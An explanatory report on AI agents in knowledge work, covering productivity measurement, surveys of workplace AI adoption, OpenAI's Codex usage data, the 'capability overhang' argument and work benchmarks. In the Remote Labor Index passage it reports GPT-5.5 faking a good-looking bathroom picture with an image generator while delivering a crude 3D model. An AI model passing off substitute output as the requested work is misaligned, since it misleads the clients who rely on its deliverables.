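# Delegating knowledge work to AI agents: why access outruns use, and what productivity gains have been measured

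## What it means to hand work to an AI agent, and how the effect is measured

An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task on a person's behalf, opening files, running other programs or visiting websites as needed. It uses a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Software developers adopted agents first, but companies now also sell them to knowledge workers in general, meaning people whose jobs consist mainly of producing, analysing or communicating information. Most knowledge workers who could hand work to an agent do so rarely, or only for small jobs. Researchers disagree about why, and about how much people gain from handing work over. They disagree about the gains partly because "productivity" can mean different things, such as minutes saved on an email or extra revenue at the end of the year.

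### One month of expenses

Suppose an office manager has to reconcile a month of the team's expenses and write a one-page summary for the finance director. Every charge on the company card needs a budget category and either a receipt or an explanation of why the receipt is missing.

Working by hand, the manager downloads the card statement, opens the receipts one at a time, ticks off the matches in a spreadsheet, emails a colleague about a missing hotel bill, adds up the categories and writes the page.

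An assistant is an AI tool that answers or drafts within a conversation and leaves the next step to the user. The manager can paste forty charges into an assistant and ask for likely categories, ask for a formula that flags duplicates, and later paste in the totals and get a draft of the summary. The manager copies each answer from the chat window into the spreadsheet, works out what is still missing and types the next request.

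An agent takes on the whole job. The manager gives it access to the statement and the folder of receipts, describes what the finished spreadsheet and summary should contain, and sets some limits, such as not emailing anyone and never guessing at a missing receipt. The agent reads the files, matches the charges, builds the spreadsheet, drafts the page and lists whatever it could not match. The manager still has to spend time checking whether the work is right.

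| Step | By hand | With an assistant | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the result must contain | Manager | Manager | Manager, in the instructions |
| Plan the order of work | Manager | Manager | Agent |
| Gather the statement and receipts | Manager | Manager | Agent, where it has access |
| Match and categorise the charges | Manager | Assistant suggests, manager enters | Agent |
| Explain charges without a receipt | Manager | Manager | Agent lists them, manager explains |
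| Write the summary | Manager | Assistant drafts, manager edits | Agent |
| Check the result | Manager | Manager, answer by answer | Manager, during the work or at the end |

Delegation means handing over a whole task in this way, so that the person specifies and checks the work but does not do it. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these systems, describes the same sequence, in which the requester states what should be done, the agent acts on files and records, and the result is checked against the request. The survey also notes that one assignment can produce several outputs that have to agree with each other. In the expenses case, a correct spreadsheet is not much use if the summary gives a total from an earlier draft, so the manager has to check the two together.

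People who delegate work to an AI agent can give up more or less control over it. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a request can leave the agent free to choose its own sub-tasks or prescribe them closely, and the person can monitor the work continuously, at intervals, or only when some event calls for attention. Much of the research on agents reduces this range to two kinds: interactive agents, which work while the user watches and steers, and autonomous agents, which work alone on a task until they finish it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) calls them "sync" and "async" agents and adds that the line between them is blurring, because products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way.

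The line between assistants and agents is also blurry. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) treats OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT as conversational and Codex as agentic, but qualifies both labels. In the week before 11 June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns (a turn is one request and the response to it) used at least one external tool, such as a web browser, compared with 60.3% of Codex turns. Some of the Codex turns that used no tool were plain conversation. Tool use is also only a rough sign of delegation, because a chatbot that looks up a train time has used a tool without taking over anyone's work. The request is a better guide than the product's name to whether someone has delegated a task.

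### Breadth and depth of use

Breadth is the share of people who use a tool at all, and depth is how much work they give it and what kind. In an office of a hundred people, eighty might ask a chatbot an occasional question, and three of those eighty might also hand the monthly accounts to an agent. A survey that measured only whether people had used AI at work would show 80% and would not distinguish those three from the rest.

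Johnston and colleagues measure breadth and depth of use separately. For breadth, they take everyone active on ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days and count the share who used Codex at least once. For depth, they take the share of output tokens that came from Codex, tokens being the small units of text that language models read and write. The token share reflects heavy use, which a head count misses. Its weakness is that a long report nobody reads adds as many tokens as an equally long one that settles a decision.

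### Four meanings of productivity

Time per task is the most common measure. In the expenses example, it would be the hours between opening the statement and sending the summary. Agents complicate this measure because the hours the agent runs and the hours the person spends are no longer the same. Some programmers in an experiment by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. A fair count includes the time spent writing the instructions and checking the result, but leaves out any waiting time the person used for other work.

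The volume of output is easy to count but can be misread. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build agents for software engineering, describes an organisation where AI-written code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month. An interviewee there could not put a monetary value on that code. Teams relied instead on softer signs, such as lower staff turnover or what the interviewee called the "swimming-pool metric", which was whether employees had more time to enjoy life outside work.

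Someone has to judge the quality of the work. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT on professional writing tasks. Three experienced professionals from the writer's occupation graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing how the writer had produced it. The correlation between their grades averaged 0.44, so even they agreed only moderately on quality.

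The other three measures are meant as proxies for value, which is the hardest of the four to observe. In a survey of technical workers, METR defines value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". It gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for a data set. Building the dashboard by hand would have taken far longer, so the speed gain, meaning how much faster a given task gets done, is large. But if nobody needed the dashboard, there is almost no value gain, meaning an increase in how much worthwhile work gets done overall.

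The two can differ even when every task is useful. In a separate note, METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing pull requests (batches of code changes that colleagues review before they go into a program). Each takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, while a document still takes an hour. The engineer continues to split the day evenly and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

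How much more productive is the engineer? The old workload took eight hours and would now take six, a gain of 33%. The new workload takes eight hours and would once have taken twelve, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies somewhere between, depending on how well extra pull requests can make up for documents that the engineer did not write. If value is the square root of documents multiplied by pull requests, it comes to about 41%. In general:

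speed gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed gain on new tasks

The range widens as the tool improves at one kind of work. In METR's second case, AI cuts the time for each pull request from five hours to one. The three figures become 67%, 124% and 200%, and the last would be a poor measure of the engineer's productivity. METR calls work that people take on only because AI has made it faster "Cadillac tasks". The ordering of the figures depends on people dividing their time sensibly and knowing how much AI helps with each task. If they misjudge this, the inequalities can reverse.

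### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who may use the tool, or on which tasks. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in results comes from the tool. Noy and Zhang had half their participants sign up for ChatGPT and the other half for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of registering. Such control makes the results harder to apply to ordinary work. The tasks took 20 to 30 minutes, fitted into a short, self-contained prompt and did not depend on precise facts, and Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in ordinary jobs.

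Some people refuse to join trials of AI agents if they may have to work without the tool, which was hardly a problem in earlier trials. METR's later experiment assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Some programmers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which agents probably help most, and METR regards its estimate as a likely lower bound.

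When researchers can't randomise who gets a tool, they can study people who choose to adopt it. A matched event study compares adopters, before and after adoption, with similar people who had not adopted the tool. This comparison can mislead because people often pick up a new tool just as they start a busy project, and would have produced more anyway. Demirer and colleagues, who study more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, pair each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier and had a similar record over the preceding twelve weeks. They use developers from a year earlier because many who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. They look for differences between the groups before adoption, find none, and run the same test on coding tools that contain no AI.

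These precautions make the comparison much more believable, though they cannot rule out every hidden difference between people who adopt an agent and people who do not. Demirer and colleagues also lack direct data on software quality, so they judge it by ratings and downloads. They warn that their figures may not apply to other kinds of work.

Usage logs are a tool's records of what people asked and what it did. They cover enormous numbers of real tasks and are the best source on what people delegate, but they don't show the same person doing the same task without the tool. Yang and colleagues (2026) partly address this gap in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*. Using data from the AI company Perplexity, they found 10,000 pairs of sessions in which users typed almost the same opening request into the company's search assistant and into its agent. They still had to estimate how long a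 person would have needed for the manual steps.

Logs also contain only the tasks that people chose to give the tool, which tend to be the ones it does well. METR (2026) analysed records from seven of its technical staff and estimated that a coding agent cut the time on the tasks they gave it by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because doing selected tasks ten times faster does not mean producing ten times as much valuable work.

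Workers' own estimates are easy to collect and can cover things that logs don't record, such as whether the work mattered, but they tend to be too high. People have to imagine a month without the tool, and many seem to base their answers on how fast their favourite tasks go. In METR's first trial, programmers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. Surveys have generally reported larger gains than field experiments, but METR cautions against attributing the whole difference to wishful thinking, because most of the surveys came later, when the tools were better.

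### Results from the assistant era

The first careful measurements came soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Noy and Zhang ran their trial in January and February 2023 with 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and human-resources staff. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, from a base of 27 minutes, and raised quality by 18%, with the largest improvements in quality among people who had written poorly on their first task. Most participants handed in the chatbot's text with little or no editing. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a software company that introduced an assistant in stages to about 5,000 customer-support workers. The tool suggested replies during live chats, which the workers could edit or ignore. Workers with access resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, and novices and less skilled workers resolved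 34% more. A later version of the paper puts the average gain at 15% and the gain for less skilled workers at about 30%, and reports a small fall in quality among the most skilled. Workers with the assistant did as well after two months in the job as workers without it who had more than six months' experience. Both studies tested tools that suggested or drafted text while a person decided what to do next. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) finds that every study in the wider literature to which they belong examined code completion or conversational help. The 14% and 40% figures are still cited as estimates of AI's effect on office work, but both studies predate agents and did not measure the effect of delegating tasks to them.

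## How many workers use AI tools and agents, and how deeply

About half of American employees now use AI at work, and about one in six uses it every day. Surveys measure this use fairly well, but they are much less useful for measuring delegation because most of their questions are about AI in general and don't distinguish chatbots from agents. Most evidence on agents comes from the companies that sell them, and OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures.

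### Surveys of workers

Gallup regularly surveys a random sample of US employees about how often they use AI in their role. In August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*.

The 53% includes people who rarely use AI. Respondents choose from seven answers, ranging from daily to never (The Common Sense, *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*, 2026), and Gallup counts as a user anyone who picks "a few times a year" or something more frequent. Frequent use is growing faster than occasional use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gave the same three figures for August 2025 as 45%, 23% and 10%, from a survey of 23,068 employees. In a year, the share who used AI daily grew by about 60%, while the share who used it at all grew by less than a fifth.

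Gallup got lower figures in *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), conducted with the non-profit Jobs for the Future. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of the workers in that study used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. The study covered more than 17,000 people, including contractors and others outside the regular payroll, which probably explains part of the difference. An Ipsos poll for the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, also put weekly use at three in ten. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users were more likely to have good jobs already. Among weekly users, 52% held what the Gallup study calls a "quality job", a measure that includes pay, safety, schedules and a say in decisions, compared with 32% of people who never used AI.

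Workers in Europe are less likely than those in the United States to use generative AI for their jobs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries between 19 January and 2 February 2026. They described generative AI, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In the United States 43% said yes, compared with 32% across the six European countries, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK. Differences in workers' demographics, occupations, industries and firm sizes account for a little over half the gap. The respondents came from a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample, but the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's workforce. They regard their figures as a lower bound because people may not count reading an AI-written search summary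 as using AI.

None of these surveys isolates knowledge workers, but Gallup separates jobs that can be done from home from those that cannot. In the last quarter of 2025, it found that among people in remote-capable jobs, 66% used AI, 40% used it frequently and 19% used it daily. In other jobs, the figures were 32%, 17% and 7%. Since most people in remote-capable jobs did not use AI daily either, including other jobs in the average only partly explains the low overall rate of daily use. Even in the technology industry, which had the highest rate, only 44% of workers used AI daily in August 2026. Finance came next at 29%.

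### Surveys of firms

Surveys of businesses produce much lower numbers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI in the survey rounds from 14 December 2025 to 3 May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. The survey asks whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks, a question reproduced in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

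Under a fifth of businesses use AI, while nearly half of workers do, mainly because most businesses are small. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, shows that 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees and that together they employ about 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives a rate of about 37% for firms with at least 250 employees. Counting every firm equally therefore produces a low figure. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by their number of employees, the share using AI rises from 18% to 32%.

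Estimates of AI use also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used in "producing goods or services". Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, says this could easily miss a business that uses AI only to automate its customer service. By that narrow definition, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to about 10% in September 2025. In European data, Bick and colleagues found that about five times as many firms used AI for any business purpose as used it for production. They think the broader question the Census Bureau now asks still undercounts AI use.

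Executives give the highest figures. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior managers about AI in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. Weighted by employment, their answers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI, and 54% at firms that used large language models. Allen treats these estimates as a good upper bound on how many workers have access to AI, and notes that senior managers may feel some pressure to say their firm uses it.

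The adoption gap is the difference between how many workers could use a tool and how many regularly use it for real work. Allen's sources allow a rough estimate for November 2025. Up to 54% of workers had an employer that used language models that month, while about 41% used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it in the past week and 12% used it daily. The 54% is a better measure of access than the 78%, which also includes older kinds of AI that most employees never use, but it is still too high because a firm may have bought the tool for only one department.

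Employees' own answers also suggest a gap between access and use. In August 2026, 49% told Gallup that their organisation had brought in AI tools, and 32% used AI at least a few times a week. Even if all the frequent users worked at organisations with AI tools, 17% of all employees would still work at such an organisation and use AI less often or never. The true figure is probably larger, since some frequent users bring their own tools to work.

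| Source | When | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | August 2026 | US employees | AI, a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | US employees | AI, a few times a week or more | 32% |
| Chalfant, on Gallup and Jobs for the Future | Reported October 2026 | US workers, including contractors | AI, at least weekly | 28% |
| Bick and colleagues | January to February 2026 | Workers in the US and six European countries | Generative AI for the job | 43% (US), 32% (Europe) |
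| U.S. Census Bureau | December 2025 to May 2026 | US businesses, each counted once | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 17–20% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | US businesses, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Allen, on the Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | US executives, weighted by employment | Firm has adopted AI | 78% |

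### How much work people give to AI

Workers still spend only a small part of the working week using AI. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports May 2026 results from a US survey series on which Bick and colleagues modelled their own. In that month, 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work, up from 40.7% in November, but it took up only 6.3% of all working hours. In a forty-hour week, that would average about two and a half hours across all workers, including those who never use it, or between five and six hours per user if users work ordinary hours.

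Most of that use is help with writing or looking things up. In the second quarter of 2026, 51% of AI users used it for writing and editing and 49% for search or research, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. Only 16% used it for automation, the category closest to delegation. Since about half of employees used AI at all, that is roughly 8% of the workforce, and some of them may have automated only simple tasks, such as filing email. Frequent users were much more likely than infrequent ones to automate something (21% compared with 8%). A later Gallup article, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), reports that frequent users now spend less time searching and writing, but most have noticed no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes. This is consistent with people mostly using AI to speed up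 single steps of a job they still do themselves.

A small group of workers reports saving much more time with AI than the rest. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 20,275 US workers between 21 June and 11 August 2026. About 45% used AI for work at least once a month, and another 10% had tried it only once or twice. Just 8% of workers accounted for half of all the hours that respondents said they had saved. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, and a few people who greatly overestimate their savings would make the hours look more concentrated than they are. But the concentration is so strong that exaggeration seems unlikely to explain all of it, and it fits the differences between industries. In information and technology, 74% of workers said they saved at least an hour a week, compared with 26% in health care and social assistance.

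For its *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026), published in May, Microsoft surveyed 20,000 AI users in ten countries. It classed 16% of them as "Frontier Professionals", who use agents for multi-step work and build multi-agent systems. The share of all workers must be lower, because the survey excluded people who did not use AI. The label is also an imperfect measure of delegation, because Microsoft's description includes rethinking how work is organised and helping to set a team's standards for AI use. Someone who hands the monthly accounts to an agent but does neither of these might not qualify.

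The company also analysed more than 100,000 conversations with its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, from one week in February 2026. It classed 49% of what users were trying to do as mental work, such as analysis and problem-solving, and 17% as producing something. In the survey, 86% of AI users said they treated the tool's output as a starting point, which suggests that even regular users tend to keep control of the task. Microsoft sells both assistants and agents, so it has an interest in showing that its advanced users do well.

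### OpenAI's study of Codex

Johnston and colleagues' study of OpenAI's agent Codex comes closer to measuring delegation, because it uses records of what people asked the agent to do. Codex started in April 2025 as a tool that programmers ran by typing commands. In the first five months of 2026, its weekly users increased more than fivefold, with the fastest growth among people who weren't developers. Johnston and colleagues have an obvious conflict of interest, since they all work for OpenAI or did the research as its paid contractors, and nobody outside the company has the same data.

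The figures below compare people with personal ChatGPT accounts, people whose employer pays for a business account, and OpenAI's own staff. They cover the 28 days to 11 June 2026.

| | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |

The user shares leave out people who use neither ChatGPT nor Codex, and any work done with another company's agent. Individual users also include students and people using ChatGPT for personal tasks, so the figure of under 1% doesn't show how many knowledge workers delegate. The 17.3% is more relevant because it covers people with an account through work, but it applies only to organisations that already pay OpenAI.

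A few heavy users are enough to make Codex's share of tokens much larger than its share of users. Individual users generated 16.5% of their tokens on Codex and the other 83.5% on ChatGPT. If 1% of these users had used Codex, the average Codex user would have generated about twenty times as many tokens on Codex as the average user generated on ChatGPT. The true share of users was under 1%, so the ratio must have been higher. The same calculation for organisational users gives a ratio of about ten.

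The ratio partly reflects who adopts agents, since keen users of AI tend to try new tools first. Codex also generates more text than a chatbot does. An agent that reconciles a month of expenses may write code, run it, fix it and produce two documents, whereas a chatbot would have answered a single question. The ratio therefore does not mean that Codex users get ten or twenty times as much done.

The study reports Codex's share of tokens in two ways for each occupation. Among legal staff at organisations outside OpenAI, Codex accounted for an average of 1.9% of each person's tokens but 17.6% of all the tokens that legal staff generated. Johnston and colleagues calculate the smaller figure by averaging each person's Codex share, so everyone counts equally. They calculate the larger one by pooling all the tokens, so heavy users count for more.

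A hypothetical legal department gives nearly the same numbers. Forty-nine of its fifty lawyers use only ChatGPT and generate 10,000 tokens each in a month. The fiftieth generates 112,000, 95% of them from Codex. Codex's share of each lawyer's tokens averages 1.9% (95% divided by fifty), but its share of the department's total is just under 18% (about 106,000 of 602,000 tokens). Only one lawyer uses an agent, but a manager who saw only the 18% figure might conclude that legal work was moving to agents.

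Engineers show the same pattern, with higher shares. Codex generated 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens, but 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined. The typical engineer at these organisations therefore still used a chatbot for most AI work, even though agents have been available longest in software.

### Larger tasks and several agents at once

Codex users are giving it larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a language model read a sample of requests and estimate how long each would take an experienced person without AI. The share of sampled individual users who made at least one request in the month estimated at an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share who made a request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. People tend to ask for the largest piece of work first and then refine it. The first request in a conversation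 was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work.

This is good evidence that people are asking agents to do larger tasks, but weaker evidence that agents now do a day's work for a quarter of users. The model rated people's requests without checking whether the agent completed them. A user needed only one large request in a month to count, so people who used Codex more often had more chances to qualify. The sample was also small and partly self-selected, consisting of 0.1% of individual accounts, all of which had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

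Agents also let a person run several jobs at once. In the week before 11 June, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at the same time, and most of the others never had more than two. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% kept to one at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point. The median employee's agents ran for a total of two and a half hours on 11 June. For the top 1% of employees, the daily total had reached about 71 hours, counting each agent's hours separately. Someone with that many agents spends the day assigning and reviewing work, much as a manager does.

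Codex users can also save instructions for a recurring job as a "skill". The office manager with the monthly expenses could write down the budget categories and the rules for missing receipts once, and have the agent follow them every month. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. At OpenAI the share was 96.2%. Some skills come with the product, so not all of the growth is due to people writing their own.

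Most of what people delegate to Codex still involves software, including checking code and managing applications. At organisations other than OpenAI, staff in sales, marketing and recruiting often use it to produce documents. OpenAI's own staff delegate a wider mix of tasks, including more research and more of the routine work of departments such as sales and recruiting.

### How Codex spread inside OpenAI

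At the start of 2026, Codex was mainly an engineers' tool, even at OpenAI. Engineers there already used it for more than half of their AI work, measured by output tokens, while legal and recruiting staff barely used it. In legal, recruiting and other departments that started late, Codex's share of output tokens rose to about 20% by early April and then to 75% within a month. By June it was above 90% in almost every department.

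The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many. Token counts measure how heavily people used the tools, not how much useful work they finished.

Johnston and colleagues point out that in the second half of 2025, OpenAI's staff used Codex much as outside organisations do now, with engineers well ahead of everyone else. Other companies might therefore be only several months behind OpenAI. But few companies resemble it. Its staff know the models well, face no usage limits, and work close to the people who build them.

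Johnston and colleagues think adoption depends on more than what a model can do, because their three groups differed widely, and they argue that people would otherwise use a model in similar ways wherever it was available. Other factors may matter too, such as whether the agent can reach the right files, what managers expect, what skills people have and who reviews the work. The jump in the spring of 2026 doesn't show which of these matters most, because Codex was improving over the same months and OpenAI was running training sessions and pressing its departments to adopt it.

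## The view that people underuse tools that already work

OpenAI attributes the adoption gap to most people not having learned to make full use of AI tools, which can already do a great deal of professional work. It calls the difference between what the tools can do and what people use them for a capability overhang. If OpenAI is right, workers could get much more from today's AI agents by changing what they ask them to do.

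### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI published two accounts of the overhang in January 2026. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report written mainly for governments, defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical user does with them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), a shorter statement, defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. The two definitions differ because someone can use a tool heavily and get little value from it.

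The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Current AI systems do much professional work well.
2. The same systems are available to nearly everyone.
3. Some people get far more out of them than others do.
4. The difference must therefore lie in how people use the systems.

OpenAI compares AI to steam engines and semiconductors, which brought their largest economic gains once they were in everyday use. It distinguishes access to AI from "agency", which it defines as the ability and incentive to use AI for real work. People with only access tend to ask a chatbot simple questions when they could delegate whole tasks. OpenAI also warns that the overhang may widen because models are improving faster than people are adopting them. It cites METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months.

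### How well models do professional work

The main evidence for the first premise is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from realistic work tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own jobs. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the average task takes a professional about seven hours. In one task, summarised by Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an account manager at a medical-equipment maker has to prepare a quotation in Excel from a price list, following international health standards.

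A model and a professional each complete the task. Another expert from the same occupation then compares the two results without being told which is which, and spends over an hour on each comparison. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Experts can sometimes guess from the style which work came from a model, and two experts who judge the same pair agree only 71% of the time.

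Scores have risen quickly. In the first results, from October 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, and OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's launch pages for newer models give no comparable figure. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, has only ratings from an outside version of the test that ranks models against one another. *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, has no GDPval score but includes results on harder tests. The model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers long-running professional work in 55 fields, and 50% on a set of OpenAI's own design tasks.

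AI agents do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, runs the test with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test consists of 240 projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork, each with a brief, input files and the freelancer's finished work. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

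The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the test came out. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

GPT-5.5 therefore matched professionals in about 85% of comparisons on one test and 6% of projects on the other. The kind of work probably explains most of the difference. Remote Labor Index projects include 3D models, animated advertisements and architectural drawings, and agents are still weak at using graphical software and judging their own work. When a client asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 faked a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and untextured. The projects' greater length does not seem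 to be the cause, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer.

Brand and Burnham compare the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, in which the agent has to find the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Freelance projects, mostly visual |
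| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files the agent receives | Only those it needs | Many it does not need | Only those it needs |
| Who judges the work | Human experts | An AI model, against a checklist | Human experts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

GDPval is a better guide than the Remote Labor Index to whether an agent can do a job like reconciling a month of expenses. The first premise, that the tools already work, is well supported for self-contained work on documents, spreadsheets and analysis, but false for much of the visual work that freelancers do.

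### Whether everyone has the same tools

The second premise is roughly true of the tools that individuals can get for themselves. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, free users of Codex got a mid-sized version called Terra, and paying users could choose the stronger Sol. Terra scored 50.4% on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 52.7% for Sol and 46.9% for GPT-5.5. On that test, the free users' model therefore outscored GPT-5.5, which had produced the 84.9% GDPval result.

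Access is less equal for the newest models and for people who depend on their employer for it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only to paying customers, and left it switched off for large organisations until an administrator enabled it. An employee whose administrator leaves it off cannot gain access by learning to use AI better.

### How OpenAI measured the sevenfold gap

OpenAI's best-known evidence for the third premise is that the typical "power user" of ChatGPT, at the 95th percentile of use, uses seven times as much of its "thinking capabilities" as the typical user, at the median. OpenAI measured this by counting reasoning tokens, which a model generates while it works through a problem. It compared only people active in a given month on ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan, so that everyone had the same models.

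Part of the gap comes from how often people use ChatGPT. Power users used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, which implies they also sent somewhat more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user, not counting their work in Codex.

The overhang is the gap between what the tools can do and how people use them, but the sevenfold figure only compares some users with others. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is an imperfect proxy and thinks the true overhang is larger, partly because the comparison leaves out people on the more expensive Pro plan.

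However, the sevenfold gap in ChatGPT use is not evidence of underuse on its own, because a wide gap between the 95th percentile and the median is normal when people do different work. Completion times for projects in the Remote Labor Index follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of large values. The median is 11.5 hours and the mean is 28.9, so a project at the 95th percentile takes about nine times as long as a median one. That spread comes from differences between the projects, not underuse of a tool. The comparison does not fully explain the ChatGPT gap, though, because a month of use adds together many tasks, which should even out some of the variation between people.

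OpenAI has also repeated the figure in looser forms. It equates seven times the "thinking power" with seven times the computing power, although a model also uses computing power to read the request and write the answer. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, comparing frontier users with "the average user" and calling the difference one of "intelligence". The original comparison was with the median user. Heavy users pull the average above the median, so the gap between power users and the average must be smaller than sevenfold. If reasoning tokens also followed a log-normal distribution, power users would use about three and a half times the average.

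### Other explanations for the difference

Heavy users may have jobs that suit the tool. OpenAI notes that models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so a financial analyst may use more reasoning tokens than a receptionist even if both use ChatGPT as well as they could. OpenAI's comparison of countries shows how much the mix of users can matter. ChatGPT Plus subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning. A likely reason, which OpenAI mentions, is that the $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay for it tend to be unusually keen users.

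Differences between jobs probably don't fully explain who uses these tools, because use varies widely even within the same occupation. Johnston and colleagues found this among legal staff using Codex, and OpenAI's legal staff adopted the agent much faster than their jobs are likely to have changed. Some people have also never tried basic features. Among active ChatGPT Enterprise users, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Job differences can explain some of this, but it seems unlikely that 12% of these users never need to look anything up.

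It is harder to show that heavy use produces value, because reasoning tokens spent on failed attempts count as much as any others. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it promoted the model partly by saying it did better work with fewer tokens. By OpenAI's January measure, people who switched to a more efficient model would seem to be using AI less deeply.

OpenAI supports a link between use and value by citing a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of ChatGPT's advanced features reported saving more time. The survey is relevant, but workers tend to overestimate the time they save, and those with the most to gain are also likely to explore the advanced features first. OpenAI also claims that power users "can produce more economically valuable work" but offers no measurement of that work.

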